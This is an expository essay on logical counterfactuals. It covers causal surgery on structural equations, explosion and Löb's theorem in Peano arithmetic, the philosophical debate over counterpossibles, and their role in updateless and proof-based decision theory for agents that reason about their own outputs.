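# Logical counterfactuals: defining what would follow if a logical or mathematical fact were different

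## From causal surgery to logical counterfactuals

A logical counterfactual is a statement about what would follow if a logical or mathematical fact were different. For example, suppose a program f divides a whole number by 5 and returns the remainder. On the input 17 it returns 2 on every working computer, because 17 = 3 × 5 + 2. A logical counterfactual about f could describe what would follow if f(17) were 1.

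Part of the answer is easy. If a program g calls f(17) and adds 10, it actually returns 12, and it seems that it would have returned 11 if f(17) had been 1. But suppose someone else has written a program h that never calls f and simply subtracts 5 from 17 until less than 5 remains. Would h also return 1? Would 17 then equal 3 × 5 + 1, which is 16? *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, 2015) states the general problem. If a deterministic algorithm violates the laws of logic to produce a different output, which laws does it violate, and how does that affect other algorithms? The paper leaves open whether these questions are meaningful.

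Logical counterfactuals arise most naturally in decision theory. An agent deliberates by asking what would happen under each available choice, but if the agent is a deterministic procedure, it will only ever output one of those choices. In the notation of *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), the agent asks what would happen if f(x) = c, while an outside observer knows that f(x) = b and no other output is possible. The question becomes pressing when, say, two copies of one program play a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the same procedure with the same input gives the same output wherever and whenever it runs.

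If a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, a computer might show 1 as the value of f(17). That is a valid counterfactual, but it concerns one machine. Other machines would still return 2, and arithmetic would be unchanged. The logical counterfactual supposes that f(17) itself equals 1. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) explains that for an event to have gone differently in a deterministic world, either the laws of nature must have been violated or the background conditions must have been different. The proposition f(17) = 1 has no background conditions to change, because the input 17 and the definition of f are both part of it, so the laws of arithmetic would have to be violated.

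### Two kinds of "if"

A counterfactual conditional has the form "if A had been the case, B would have been the case". The "if" of elementary logic, the material conditional, is much weaker. It is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. If f(17) is not in fact 1, the material conditionals "if f(17) = 1, then g returns 11" and "if f(17) = 1, then g returns 900" are therefore both true. A useful theory of logical counterfactuals has to make the first true and the second false.

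No truth table can define counterfactuals, because the truth values of the parts do not settle the truth value of the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives two examples about the singer Janis Joplin, who died in 1970 and disliked consumerism. "If she were alive today, she would metabolise food" is true, and "If she were alive today, she would drive a Mercedes-Benz" is false, yet both have a false antecedent and a false consequent.

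The answer depends partly on what one holds fixed. Goodman (1947), in *The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals*, noticed that adding a condition to the antecedent can make a true counterfactual false. For example, this match would have lit if I had struck it, but not if I had struck it in a room without oxygen. The first claim assumes that the match is dry, that oxygen is present and that the laws of chemistry hold, and Goodman found it hard to list such conditions without using further counterfactuals. The antecedent f(17) = 1 raises a different problem, because one would like to hold fixed the definition of f and the rules of division, which together refute it.

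### Surgery on a causal graph

For causes and effects, there is a largely mechanical recipe for working out what would follow if a cause were different. A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. A node's parents are the variables with arrows into it, and a structural equation computes the node's value from theirs.

Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models*, illustrate the recipe with a firing squad. The Captain signals the squad to shoot (C = 1) or to release the prisoner (C = 0). Bob, one of the riflemen, fires (B = 1) exactly when the Captain signals. The other riflemen obey the signal too, so the prisoner dies (T = 1) if the Captain signals or Bob fires:

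B = C

T = B or C

Bob fired and the prisoner died. Would the prisoner have lived if Bob had not fired?

1. Work back from the observations to the nodes that have no parents. Bob fired and B = C, so C = 1.
2. Strike out the equation B = C and write B = 0 in its place. On the graph, this cuts the arrow from C to B.
3. Recompute everything downstream of B. Now T = 0 or 1, which is 1.

| | C | B | T |
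|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After setting B = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The prisoner would have died anyway. The arrow is cut so that the Captain's signal keeps its value. With the arrow in place, someone reasoning from evidence would conclude from Bob's silence that the Captain had given no signal. In other cases the downstream value does change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two switches and a light that is on only when both switches are up, L = A and B. Switch A is up, switch B is down, and the light is off. Setting B to 1 while leaving A at 1 changes L from 0 to 1.

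The surgery recipe has critics even for causal counterfactuals. In 2005 the philosopher Eric Hiddleston gave the example of a cannon that produces a flash and a bang at the same moment when lit. Nobody lit it, so there was neither. "If there had been a flash, there would have been a bang" sounds true, but surgery makes it false, because it turns on the flash, removes its dependence on the fuse and leaves the bang at 0. The natural explanation is that people reason from the flash back to its cause, then forward to the bang. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* treats the two ways of reasoning as fit for different tasks, with backward reasoning suited to diagnosis. Surgery is the obvious model for choosing an action, because the choice depends on what the action would bring about.

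Causal surgery works because of three features of the graph. First, the graph is acyclic, meaning that no path of arrows leads back to its starting point, so we can always recompute parents before children. Second, a single equation gives each node its value from its parents' values, so those values allow only one answer. Third, a new equation for a variable V leaves every variable except V and its descendants unchanged. Briggs (2012), in *Interventionist counterfactuals*, relies on this in a proof about acyclic models, along with the fact that V and the unchanged variables together determine the descendants.

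Equations that form a cycle may have several solutions or none. For binary variables, the equations X = Y and Y = X have two solutions, both 0 or both 1, while X = Y and Y = not X have none. Balke and Pearl extend their method to systems with feedback, but this requires solving the equations together, and in general they are not guaranteed to have a single solution.

The arrows in this recipe need not stand for causes. If Socrates had not existed, the set whose only member is Socrates would not have existed either, though we would not say that Socrates causes the set. Some philosophers already use structural equations to model this kind of dependence. So we can reasonably hope that a graph of logical dependence could handle counterfactuals about f(17) the way the firing-squad graph handles counterfactuals about Bob. Proofs are the most obvious place to look for such a graph.

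### Proof, Peano arithmetic and explosion

A formal system consists of machine-checkable axioms and rules of inference. A formal proof is a finite list of formulas, each either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier formulas. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard system for the natural numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* presents PA as a handful of axioms about zero, successor (the next number), addition and multiplication, plus induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and the successor of every number with the property also has it, then all numbers have it.

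If x′ is the number after x, then 1 is 0′ and 2 is 0′′. The proof that 1 + 1 = 2 takes three steps. The axiom x + y′ = (x + y)′ gives 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′. The axiom x + 0 = x gives 0′ + 0 = 0′. Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0′ + 0′ = 0′′.

PA can prove facts about programs as well as sums. Wolfgang Schwarz's lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* include the result that even a much weaker arithmetic can represent every computable function. So PA proves the sentence expressing f(17) = 2 and refutes the one expressing f(17) = 1.

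If we add f(17) = 1 to PA as a new axiom, the old proof of f(17) = 2 still stands, so 1 = 2. Subtracting 1 from both sides gives 0 = 1, and multiplying by any number n gives 0 = n, so all numbers are equal. This is an instance of explosion, the principle that a contradiction implies every proposition. From A we can infer "A or Q" for any Q, and from "A or Q" and "not A" we can infer Q. PA with the new axiom therefore proves both that g returns 11 and that g returns 900. The material conditional has the same problem, since it is true for any consequent when its antecedent is false. Possible-world semantics doesn't help either, because it evaluates a counterfactual at the nearest possible worlds where its antecedent holds, and f(17) = 1 holds at no possible world.

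### Propositions as nodes

Surgery is attractive here because it removes something before adding a new premise, rather than adding the premise to everything already believed. Bunthut, a user of the forum LessWrong, tried to apply the same method directly to logic. In this version, the nodes are propositions and the edges are inferences. One starts from ⊤, the always-true proposition, and hopes never to reach ⊥, the always-false one. To evaluate "if f(17) were 1", one changes that node and recomputes what lies downstream.

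The trouble starts with drawing the arrows. Modus ponens, the most familiar rule of inference, takes two premises: from A and "if A then B", infer B. Suppose one draws an arrow to B from each premise. B may also follow from C and "if C then B", which adds two more arrows. The picture now has four arrows into B and no record of which belong together, so it cannot distinguish "A and C are both needed" from "either would do". The proof of 1 + 1 = 2 already has this shape, since its last line needs both equations above it. As Bunthut points out, several arrows into a proposition ought to mean several ways of inferring it, and then there is no notation left for one inference with several premises. (Donald Hobson's rules of 2019, which take one premise each, are a response to this.)

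A second difficulty is that theorems have many proofs, and drawing the graph better would not remove it. In the firing squad, T has one equation, but a theorem has as many sources as it has proofs, and there are always infinitely many, if only because anyone can lengthen a proof with a detour. For example, that g returns 12 follows from f(17) = 2, but it also follows from the code of g and the calculation 17 − 5 − 5 − 5, which doesn't mention f. After a change to f(17), the proof through f leads to 11 and the other still leads to 12. The graph doesn't determine which one to use as the equation for g.

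Proofs can also form cycles. From f(17) = 2 one can infer f(17) + 1 = 3, and from f(17) + 1 = 3 one can infer f(17) = 2. Each is upstream and downstream of the other, so there is no order in which to recompute them, and the result can depend on the path taken through the graph. Cycles also connect statements that are not trivial rewordings of each other. If PA proves A and B, then it also proves "if A then B" and "if B then A", so any theorem is, by some route, a consequence of any other. Locality also fails. *sketch validity criterion for logical counterfactuals*, another LessWrong post, builds a similar graph and concludes that surgery on a single proposition would spread to arbitrarily many nodes.

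The hardest of these problems is re-derivation, which means proving the original fact again by another route after changing it. Suppose we delete f(17) = 2, cut every arrow into it, and write f(17) = 1. The axioms, the definition of f and the equation 17 = 3 × 5 + 2 all remain. From them we can prove "it is not the case that f(17) is not 2" by the same steps as before, with a double negation in front. That sentence also contradicts f(17) = 1, so explosion follows. If we delete it too, we can still derive a contradiction from f(17) + 1 = 3, then from f(17) + 2 = 4, and so on without end. Bunthut describes the same failure in a system that writes down not-X the first time it would have derived X, but otherwise reasons correctly. The system soon derives X anyway and contradicts itself.

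This doesn't happen to Bob, because once B = 0 has replaced B = C, no remaining equation can produce B = 1. To get the same guarantee in arithmetic, one would have to remove enough to block every proof of f(17) = 2, including the less obvious ones. Removing the axioms outright would remove too much, because the axioms of addition that lead back to f(17) = 2 are also needed to derive 1 + 10 = 11, which was the reason for expecting g to return 11. A satisfactory surgery has to remove more than the single sentence but less than the axioms, and neither logic nor the graph specifies exactly what to remove.

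### Two theorems about provability

We could at least require that the altered system never proves a contradiction (⊥). But to check this, we would have to show that no such proof exists, and systems like PA are limited in what they can prove about their own proofs.

PA can express such claims because a number can encode a proof. The notation □A stands for the arithmetical sentence "some number encodes a PA proof of A", so the consistency of PA is the sentence "not □⊥". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA does not prove this sentence if it is consistent. For example, suppose a program searches through all PA proofs and halts when it finds one of 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, the program runs forever, but PA cannot prove that it does. A stronger theory may prove this, but the theorem applies to that theory as well.

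The second result came from a question that Gödel's theorem inspired Leon Henkin to ask in 1952, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts. Gödel had used a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence equivalent to its own provability. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it does, by proving the general theorem that if PA proves "if □A then A", then PA proves A.

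"If □A then A" means that A is true if PA proves it. Anyone who trusts PA would accept this for every A, but by Löb's theorem, PA can prove it only for the sentences it can prove anyway.

The proof in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* rests on three facts about □. If PA proves A, it proves □A. PA proves that if □(if A then B) and □A, then □B. And PA proves that if □A, then □□A. Assume that PA proves □A → A, where the arrow is the material conditional. The rest goes as follows:

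1. By a construction of Gödel's there is a sentence S for which PA proves that S is equivalent to □S → A.
2. From S → (□S → A), the first two facts give □S → (□□S → □A).
3. The third fact gives □S → □□S, and so □S → □A.
4. With the assumption □A → A, this becomes □S → A.
5. By step 1 that sentence is equivalent to S, so PA proves S, and therefore also □S.
6. From □S and step 4, PA proves A.

The LessWrong page *Löb's theorem* notes that Gödel's second theorem is a special case. If A is ⊥, then □A → A becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which is another way of writing "not □⊥", so if PA proved its own consistency it would prove ⊥.

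A program can also illustrate Löb's theorem. Let k be a program that searches through PA proofs for one of the sentence "k returns 1", returns 1 if it finds one, and otherwise searches forever. PA can represent how k runs, so it proves that if there is a PA proof of "k returns 1", then k returns 1. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves "k returns 1". So k finds a proof and returns 1, although it may at first seem equally possible that no proof exists and k searches forever. An agent that chooses an action by searching for proofs about its own output is a more elaborate program of the same kind.

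## Conditionals with impossible antecedents, 1968 to 2018

A counterpossible is a counterfactual whose antecedent could not have been true, such as "If f(17) were 1, g would return 11." Philosophers have argued about counterpossibles for decades, mostly without programs in mind, and still disagree about whether any are false.

### Truth at the closest worlds

The standard account of counterfactuals goes back to Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973). It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Let A > B stand for "if A had been the case, B would have been the case", and let an A-world be a world where A is true. Then:

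A > B is true if and only if B is true at all the closest A-worlds.

Closeness is similarity to the actual world in the relevant respects, which depend largely on context. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) gives the example "If it hadn't snowed last night, then John's train wouldn't have been late". To evaluate it, we check whether John's train is on time in all the snowless worlds that otherwise differ least from ours.

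Stalnaker held that a possible antecedent always has exactly one closest world, while Lewis allowed ties. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, illustrates the difference with a fair coin that nobody tosses. For Lewis, a world where it lands heads and one where it lands tails can be equally close, so neither "it would have landed heads" nor "it would have landed tails" is true, whereas for Stalnaker one of them has to be true.

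The account explains Goodman's example of the match. The closest worlds where I strike the match contain oxygen, so it lights. If we add "in a room without oxygen" to the antecedent, the closest worlds are different ones, where the match doesn't light.

If A is impossible, there are no A-worlds. There is then no closest A-world where B is false, so A > B is true whatever B is. "Every unicorn is gentle" is true for the same reason if there are no unicorns. On this account, if f(17) were 1, g would return 11, and it would also return 900. Stalnaker reached the same result by adding one absurd world where every sentence is true and evaluating counterpossibles there.

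Vacuism is the view that all counterpossibles are true, and non-vacuism is the view that some are false. Williamson, the best-known recent defender of vacuism, shows that the result doesn't depend on the details of closeness. His argument instead assumes that the truth of A > B depends on which possible worlds are A-worlds and which of those are also B-worlds.

1. If A is impossible, there are no A-worlds, and so no A-worlds that are B-worlds.
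2. Replacing B with any other sentence leaves both sets empty, so it cannot change the truth value of the conditional.
3. A > A is true, since if A were the case, A would be the case.
4. Therefore A > B is true for every B.

Anyone who accepts A > A and still wants false counterpossibles has to make their truth depend on something besides possible worlds.

### Hobbes and the circle

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes hoped to square the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. Mathematicians later proved that nobody can. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, use this pair of sentences:

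- If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured.
- If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised.

On the standard account both are true, but the sentence about the children sounds false. The example comes from Nolan's *Impossible Worlds* (1997), where the children live in the mountains of South America and would not have cared. In later versions, Hobbes succeeds in secret, so the children could not have heard about it.

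Nolan's more serious reason for rejecting vacuism is that people often need to reason about theories that cannot be true. For example, set theorists disagree about the axiom of foundation, which rules out sets that are members of themselves. Suppose the axiom is true and mathematical truths are necessary. We can still say that if it were false, there would be a set that violates it, and 1 would still not equal 2. Each side in such a dispute can work out what would follow from the other's view without concluding that everything would. We want something very similar for f(17), where we change one mathematical fact and expect some others to stay the same.

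### Nolan's impossible worlds

Nolan keeps the closest-worlds truth condition and adds impossible worlds. An impossible world is a way things could not have been or, on another definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds*, a world where the laws of logic fail. Nolan proposes that for every proposition that cannot be true, there is an impossible world where it is true. So there are worlds where f(17) = 1.

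Many philosophers take a possible world to be something like a set of sentences describing how things might be. An impossible world can then be a set of sentences describing how things could not be, perhaps an inconsistent one. A set of sentences can describe a round square table without such a table existing. Lewis could not accept this, because he thought possible worlds were concrete universes like ours. A universe containing something that literally was and was not a swan would make a contradiction true.

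Some impossible worlds are closer to ours than others. Nolan thinks the world where every proposition is true is about as unlike ours as a world could be. A world like ours except that Hobbes secretly squared the circle is much closer, and the children there are no more interested in geometry than they were in ours. So if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, it is true that the children would not have cared and false that everything would have been the case.

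Nolan also suggests that every possible world is closer than any impossible world, which he calls the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition. If A is possible, the closest A-worlds are then all possible, so ordinary counterfactuals keep the truth values they had before impossible worlds were added. Without a condition like this, an impossible world where people walk without legs might make "if I had no legs, I could not walk" false.

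He offers the condition as a conjecture and describes a case that might violate it. Intuitionistic logic is a weaker rival to classical logic in which "not not A" does not imply A. An open-minded classical logician might accept that if experts came to prefer intuitionistic logic and it led to breakthroughs in many fields, it would turn out to be correct. But those events are possible, and if classical logic is correct, it is correct at every possible world, so the condition implies that intuitionistic logic would still be incorrect.

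Berto and colleagues give a formal version. A model has a set of worlds, some of them possible, and a relation R_A for each sentence A, which links each world w to the worlds where A is true and that are otherwise like w. The conditional A > B is true at a possible world w if B is true at every world that R_A links to w. At possible worlds, the truth value of a "not", "and" or "or" sentence depends on the truth values of its parts in the usual way. At impossible worlds, the model assigns a truth value directly to every sentence, however complex.

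A model with only two worlds can make a counterpossible false. Let A be the statement "f(17) = 1", and let R_A link the actual world to a single impossible world. If A is true and "g returns 900" is false at the impossible world, then "if f(17) were 1, g would return 900" is false at the actual world.

### Inferences that fail

Because an impossible world is just a list, "A and B" can be true there while A is false. This breaks the rule that Lewis called Deduction within Conditionals, also known as closure: if A > B is true and B logically implies C, then A > C is true. Nolan imagines an electron in a distant galaxy that both has and lacks negative charge. By explosion, this contradiction implies that Nolan is a tap-dancing squid, but he denies that he would be one if there were such an electron.

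Inferences that combine two consequents can also fail. Suppose only two things were the case: there is a red rose, and there is a red apple. Then there would be a red rose, and there would be a red apple. But it would not be the case that some flower was the same colour as some fruit, since that would be a third thing.

Substituting equals for equals also becomes unreliable. Berto and colleagues compare two conditionals about Venus, which is both the Morning Star and the Evening Star. If the Morning Star were not the Evening Star, modern astronomy would be badly mistaken. If the Morning Star were not the Morning Star, the mistake would be in logic instead.

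| Inference | Possible antecedent | Impossible antecedent |
|---|---|---|
| A > A | holds | holds |
| From A and A > B, infer B | holds | holds |
| From A > B, infer A > C, where B implies C | holds | can fail |
| From A > B and A > C, infer A > (B and C) | holds | can fail |
| Substitute equals within the conditional | holds | can fail |

The middle column assumes Nolan's condition. The last column is a problem for reasoning about f(17), because the short argument that g would return 11 uses several of the inferences that can fail. We substitute 1 for f(17) in the code of g, combine this with 1 + 10 = 11, and conclude that g would return 11.

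Nolan calls such reasoning reasonable without calling it valid. For example, from "if I proved that π is rational, I would become rich", he infers that he would then own more than five dollars' worth of property. This inference fails in some impossible worlds, but he judges that the basic facts of finance still hold in the closest ones. Similarly, 1 + 10 = 11 seems to remain true in the closest worlds where f(17) = 1, but the definition of closeness doesn't guarantee it.

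Nolan deliberately leaves closeness among impossible worlds unspecified. He points out that people judge counterfactuals easily in conversation, while philosophers struggle to state which similarities matter, even for possible worlds. So he relies on our implicit grasp of similarity and expects some questions to have no determinate answer. The Strangeness of Impossibility Condition doesn't help with f(17), because it only ranks possible worlds against impossible ones, and an impossible antecedent is true only at impossible worlds.

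In 2013, Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno tried to specify what makes one impossible world closer than another. As Williamson describes their account, the closer world has fewer sentences that conflict with the background facts held fixed in the context. If two worlds tie, the closer one preserves more of the relevant implications that a speaker could work out a priori. Williamson objects that counting sentences is unlikely to work when both worlds contain infinitely many.

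Even a finite version has trouble with g. There are two worlds to compare where f(17) = 1, one where g returns 12 and one where g returns 11. If "g returns 12" is one of the background facts, the world where g returns 12 has fewer conflicts, so changing f(17) would make no difference to g. If g's output is not a background fact, the worlds can tie, and preserving implications favours 11. But then we have already decided that g's output may change, which is part of what evaluating the conditional was supposed to determine.

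### Williamson's case for vacuism

Williamson thinks that a strong, simple logic of counterfactuals is worth keeping, and that closure is part of it. Closure licenses the deductions we make when we work out what would follow from a supposition. He finds it implausible that "if" behaves differently in the rare cases where the antecedent is impossible.

He also argues that the supposed counterexamples fall apart when we think them through. Suppose someone asks you what 5 + 7 is, and you answer 11. It seems that if 5 + 7 were 13, you would still have got the sum wrong. But in an argument from 2007, Williamson keeps subtracting 1 from both sides:

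5 + 7 = 13

5 + 6 = 12

…

5 + 0 = 6

4 + 0 = 5

…

0 + 0 = 1

After twelve subtractions, 0 = 1. You gave 0 right answers, so you gave 1 right answer, which means you got the sum right. Williamson concludes that the arguments for "right" and "wrong" are equally strong, and that we prefer "wrong" only because its argument is more obvious. Repeated subtraction turns any false sum of whole numbers into an equation between 0 and some other number, and no step in the chain looks like a natural place for the change in arithmetic to stop.

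His main positive evidence is proof by contradiction. Suppose p were the largest prime, and let p! be the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to p. Dividing p! + 1 by any number from 2 to p leaves a remainder of 1, so no prime up to p divides it, and p! + 1 would be prime. But it would also be composite, because it is larger than p. No number can be both, so there is no largest prime.

This proof is naturally stated in counterfactuals, and Williamson thinks a good theory should make them all true. The step to "both prime and composite" combines two consequents, an inference that can fail if impossible worlds are allowed. More generally, a proof by contradiction shows that if something subtly impossible were the case, something obviously impossible would be. Non-vacuists introduced impossible worlds partly to make such conditionals false.

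According to Williamson, the sentence about Hobbes and the children sounds false because we rely on a rule of thumb that if we accept one of A > B and A > not-B, we should reject the other. The rule comes from how we normally judge a conditional, which is to suppose its antecedent and then judge its consequent. It works well when A is possible, but on his view it goes wrong when A is impossible, because both conditionals are then true.

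For example, "if 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would also be divisible by 3" sounds false, because the number after a multiple of 3 is never a multiple of 3. But 289 is not divisible by 3, so the supposition is contradictory, and a slightly longer deduction shows that 290 would be divisible by 3 as well. Williamson describes this as a race, in which we accept whichever conclusion we reach first and reject the other. In his view, believers in impossible worlds mistake a difference in how quickly we derive things for a difference in how close worlds are. (Some later definitions of logical counterfactuals use the length of proofs deliberately.)

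Counterpossibles can still be useful under vacuism. Williamson accepts that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5. But Andrew Wiles could not have shortened his proof of the theorem by citing this conditional, because he would first have needed a reason to believe it.

### The reply from context

Berto and colleagues accept the loss of closure and argue that it is desirable. Closure would imply that if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be both raining and not raining. They keep a restricted version of closure for possible antecedents, so ordinary counterfactual reasoning is unaffected.

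They answer the argument about 5 + 7 by saying that the conclusion depends on what we hold fixed. To conclude that you got the sum wrong, we only need to hold fixed that the question was 5 + 7, that you answered 11, and that 11 is not 13. To conclude that you got it right, we also have to hold fixed the facts about subtraction that take us from 13 down to 1. But supposing that 5 + 7 is 13 means supposing that addition works differently, so in an ordinary conversation we have little reason to keep those facts, which makes the second argument weaker than the first.

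In a mathematical proof, by contrast, everyone holds the facts about addition and multiplication fixed, so the conditionals about the largest prime come out true. In a discussion of whether there are only finitely many numbers, we might instead give up the principle that every number has a successor, and say that if there were a greatest number, there would be a greatest prime.

Williamson agrees that context matters to some extent. For example, it affects whether we say that Julius Caesar would have used catapults or nuclear weapons if he had commanded in the Korean War. But he thinks an appeal to context needs specific support, because it can block almost any valid argument. If context could let us set aside standard mathematics, he would expect the phrase "both prime and composite" to have that effect, yet the argument that uses it remains compelling. This objection is weaker than it looks,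 because Berto and colleagues also predict that the argument will be compelling in a proof.

They also test Williamson's rule of thumb, which is to reject a conditional if we have accepted its opposite. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" seems true, and so does the same sentence ending "it would not be raining". This is a weak objection, because Williamson uses conditionals of the same form to show that the rule has exceptions. Their other pair is harder for him. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be Tuesday" seems false, and so does the version ending "it would not be Tuesday". We have accepted neither, so the rule cannot explain why we would reject both.

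The reply successfully defends non-vacuism by showing that false counterpossibles are compatible with classical logic at possible worlds, and that the argument about 5 + 7 works only if we hold all of arithmetic fixed, which is the point in dispute. But it doesn't refute vacuism. The positive case for non-vacuism still rests largely on whether sentences sound true or false, and Williamson can accept that keeping those judgements requires a weaker logic without wanting to adopt one.

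However, the appeal to context doesn't solve the hardest part of the f(17) problem. As with surgery on proofs, we would have to give up part of arithmetic while keeping 1 + 10 = 11, and Berto and colleagues give no rule for choosing which part to give up.

### Truth conditions without a procedure

This debate gives anyone formalising logical counterfactuals a precise truth condition and a semantics in which "g would return 11" is true and "g would return 900" is false. But they must supply the impossible worlds and the relation R_A before they can compute either answer.

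Berto and colleagues discuss three constraints on R_A. A must be true at every world it leads to. If A is already true at a world, R_A must link that world to itself. And if A is possible, R_A must lead only to possible worlds. When A is f(17) = 1, only the requirement that A be true has any effect. Both of these models therefore satisfy all three constraints:

| At the one world that R_A leads to | Model 1 | Model 2 |
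|---|---|---|
| f(17) = 1 | true | true |
| g returns 11 | true | false |
| g returns 900 | false | true |

In Model 1, g would have returned 11, and in Model 2 it would have returned 900. The semantics gives no way to choose between the two models without first judging what g would have returned. Nolan could leave that judgement to his readers, but a program that has to evaluate its own possible outputs needs a rule it can carry out. R_A could also lead to no worlds, which would make every such conditional vacuously true again, and Huang and Wen add a rule to one of their later systems to prevent this. Philosophers have since found more precise test cases in computability theory and mathematical explanation.

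## Decision theory and the output of an algorithm, from 2009

Suppose a deterministic program chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note. It works out how much money it would have after each choice, and takes the ten. To compare the two, it had to work out what would follow if its code returned "five", even though that output is as impossible as f(17) = 1.

Conditional probability doesn't solve this problem. The probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A, which is undefined when A has probability zero, and an accurate description of the agent gives probability zero to every action it will not take. Adding a little randomness would give every action some chance of happening, but *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* explains why this can give the wrong answer. For example, an agent might almost always take a bad action and take the good one only when a cosmic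 ray hits its hardware. Given that it takes the good action, its hardware has probably been damaged, and it should expect to pay for a reset. The good action therefore looks expensive, even though it doesn't cause the damage.

### Two copies of one program

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
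|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

The opponent's payoffs mirror these. Suppose both players run the same deterministic program on the same input, and both know this.

Causal surgery on the agent's physical action leaves the opponent's action alone, because neither action causes the other. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, the expected payoffs are:

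cooperate: 2 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p

defect: 3 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1

Defecting gives 1 more than cooperating whatever p is, so both copies defect and get 1 each. But this calculation includes an impossible case, in which one copy defects while the other cooperates. If we change the output of the shared program instead, both actions change together. Cooperating then gives 2 and defecting gives 1, so the agent should cooperate, even if it cares only about its own payoff.

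Many decision theorists, including David Lewis, have defended defection even against an exact copy, because whatever the copy does, the agent does better by defecting. The disagreement is about which counterfactual should guide a choice, and anyone who prefers the second calculation needs logical counterfactuals.

The opponent doesn't have to be a perfect copy. If it matches the agent's action with probability q, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q, so cooperating is better whenever q is above 3/4.

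In August 2009, Wei Dai proposed a theory of this kind, now known as updateless decision theory (UDT), on LessWrong. In UDT, an agent evaluates the possible outputs of its algorithm instead of its physical actions, an idea that Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn also had independently. The agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation, before taking its actual observation into account.

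Soares and Fallenstein illustrate policies with a case of blackmail. A researcher who can predict an agent perfectly can release a virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays her $100 million. She releases the virus only if she expects the agent to pay. Once the virus is out, paying costs less than refusing. But an agent whose policy is to refuse never faces the virus, so an agent using UDT refuses.

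Choosing policies is not enough if the researcher bases her prediction on an old copy of the agent's source code. Causal surgery on the current agent leaves the old copy unchanged, so the agent concludes that its policy doesn't affect her prediction. UDT changes the output of the algorithm, which the old copy also runs, so a UDT agent still refuses.

### A graph with a node for the algorithm

Suppose we have a graph with a node for the algorithm A() and arrows from it to both players' actions. We can then apply the surgery procedure to this graph. For each policy, we set the node A() to that policy, recompute everything downstream, and record the expected payoff. We then choose the policy with the highest expected payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, the payoff is 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

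Nobody knows how to build such a graph in general. A sufficiently accurate model of the world contains molecules or transistors, none of them labelled "A()". Building the graph therefore requires recognising which physical processes run the same algorithm, even if a programmer wrote one copy in another language or deliberately disguised it. Even for the programs f and h, which find the remainder of 17 by different methods, it is unclear whether they should share a node.

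Finding every copy of A() would still not be enough. An opponent might, for example, do whatever the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The graph should then have two arrows into the opponent's action, one from A() and one from a random variable X that determines whether the opponent copies or reverses the agent's action. On that graph, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. A method that looks only for exact copies of A() would find none in this opponent, so it would leave the opponent's action fixed and recommend defection, as causal surgery does.

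The 80% copier refers to the agent's algorithm, but other programs may be correlated with that algorithm without referring to it, for example because they use a rough model of the agent's behavior. A satisfactory graph would have to show how a change to A() affects every other algorithm. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists*, which calls the graph-based approach timeless decision theory, expresses doubt that causal models can usefully represent much more than one algorithm running in two places.

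### Searching for proofs

The second attempt in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* does without the graph. Let E() be a program that computes the outcome for the agent, including whatever A() contributes to it. The code of E() already describes how the outcome depends on A(), so one can look for proofs about it in Peano arithmetic. The algorithm takes a list of outcomes O, sorted from best to worst, and a list of policies Π:

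1. Take each outcome o in O, starting with the best.
2. For that outcome, take each policy π in Π.
3. If PA proves "if A() = π then E() = o", return π and stop.
4. If the search ends without finding such a proof, return the first policy in Π.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, E() runs A() once for each player and looks up the payoff. The outcomes are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the policies are "cooperate" and "defect".

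Line 1 starts with the outcome 3. Line 2 tries "cooperate", and line 3 checks whether PA proves that if A() cooperates, then E() = 3. From the code of E(), PA can prove that if A() cooperates, then E() = 2, so it could prove the same statement with 3 only if it could also prove that A() does not cooperate. If we assume for now that it can't, "cooperate" fails for the outcome 3. "Defect" fails in the same way, because mutual defection gives 1. Line 1 then moves to the outcome 2, PA proves the statement for "cooperate", and the algorithm returns "cooperate". This example never reaches line 4, which is a default.

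This method doesn't require anyone to locate the copies. If the opponent's program looks different but PA can prove that it always returns the same action, that proof replaces the missing arrow. However, line 3 may require an endless search. Soares and Fallenstein give the algorithm a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a search will ever succeed, because they intend the algorithm to define the best policy, not to be run.

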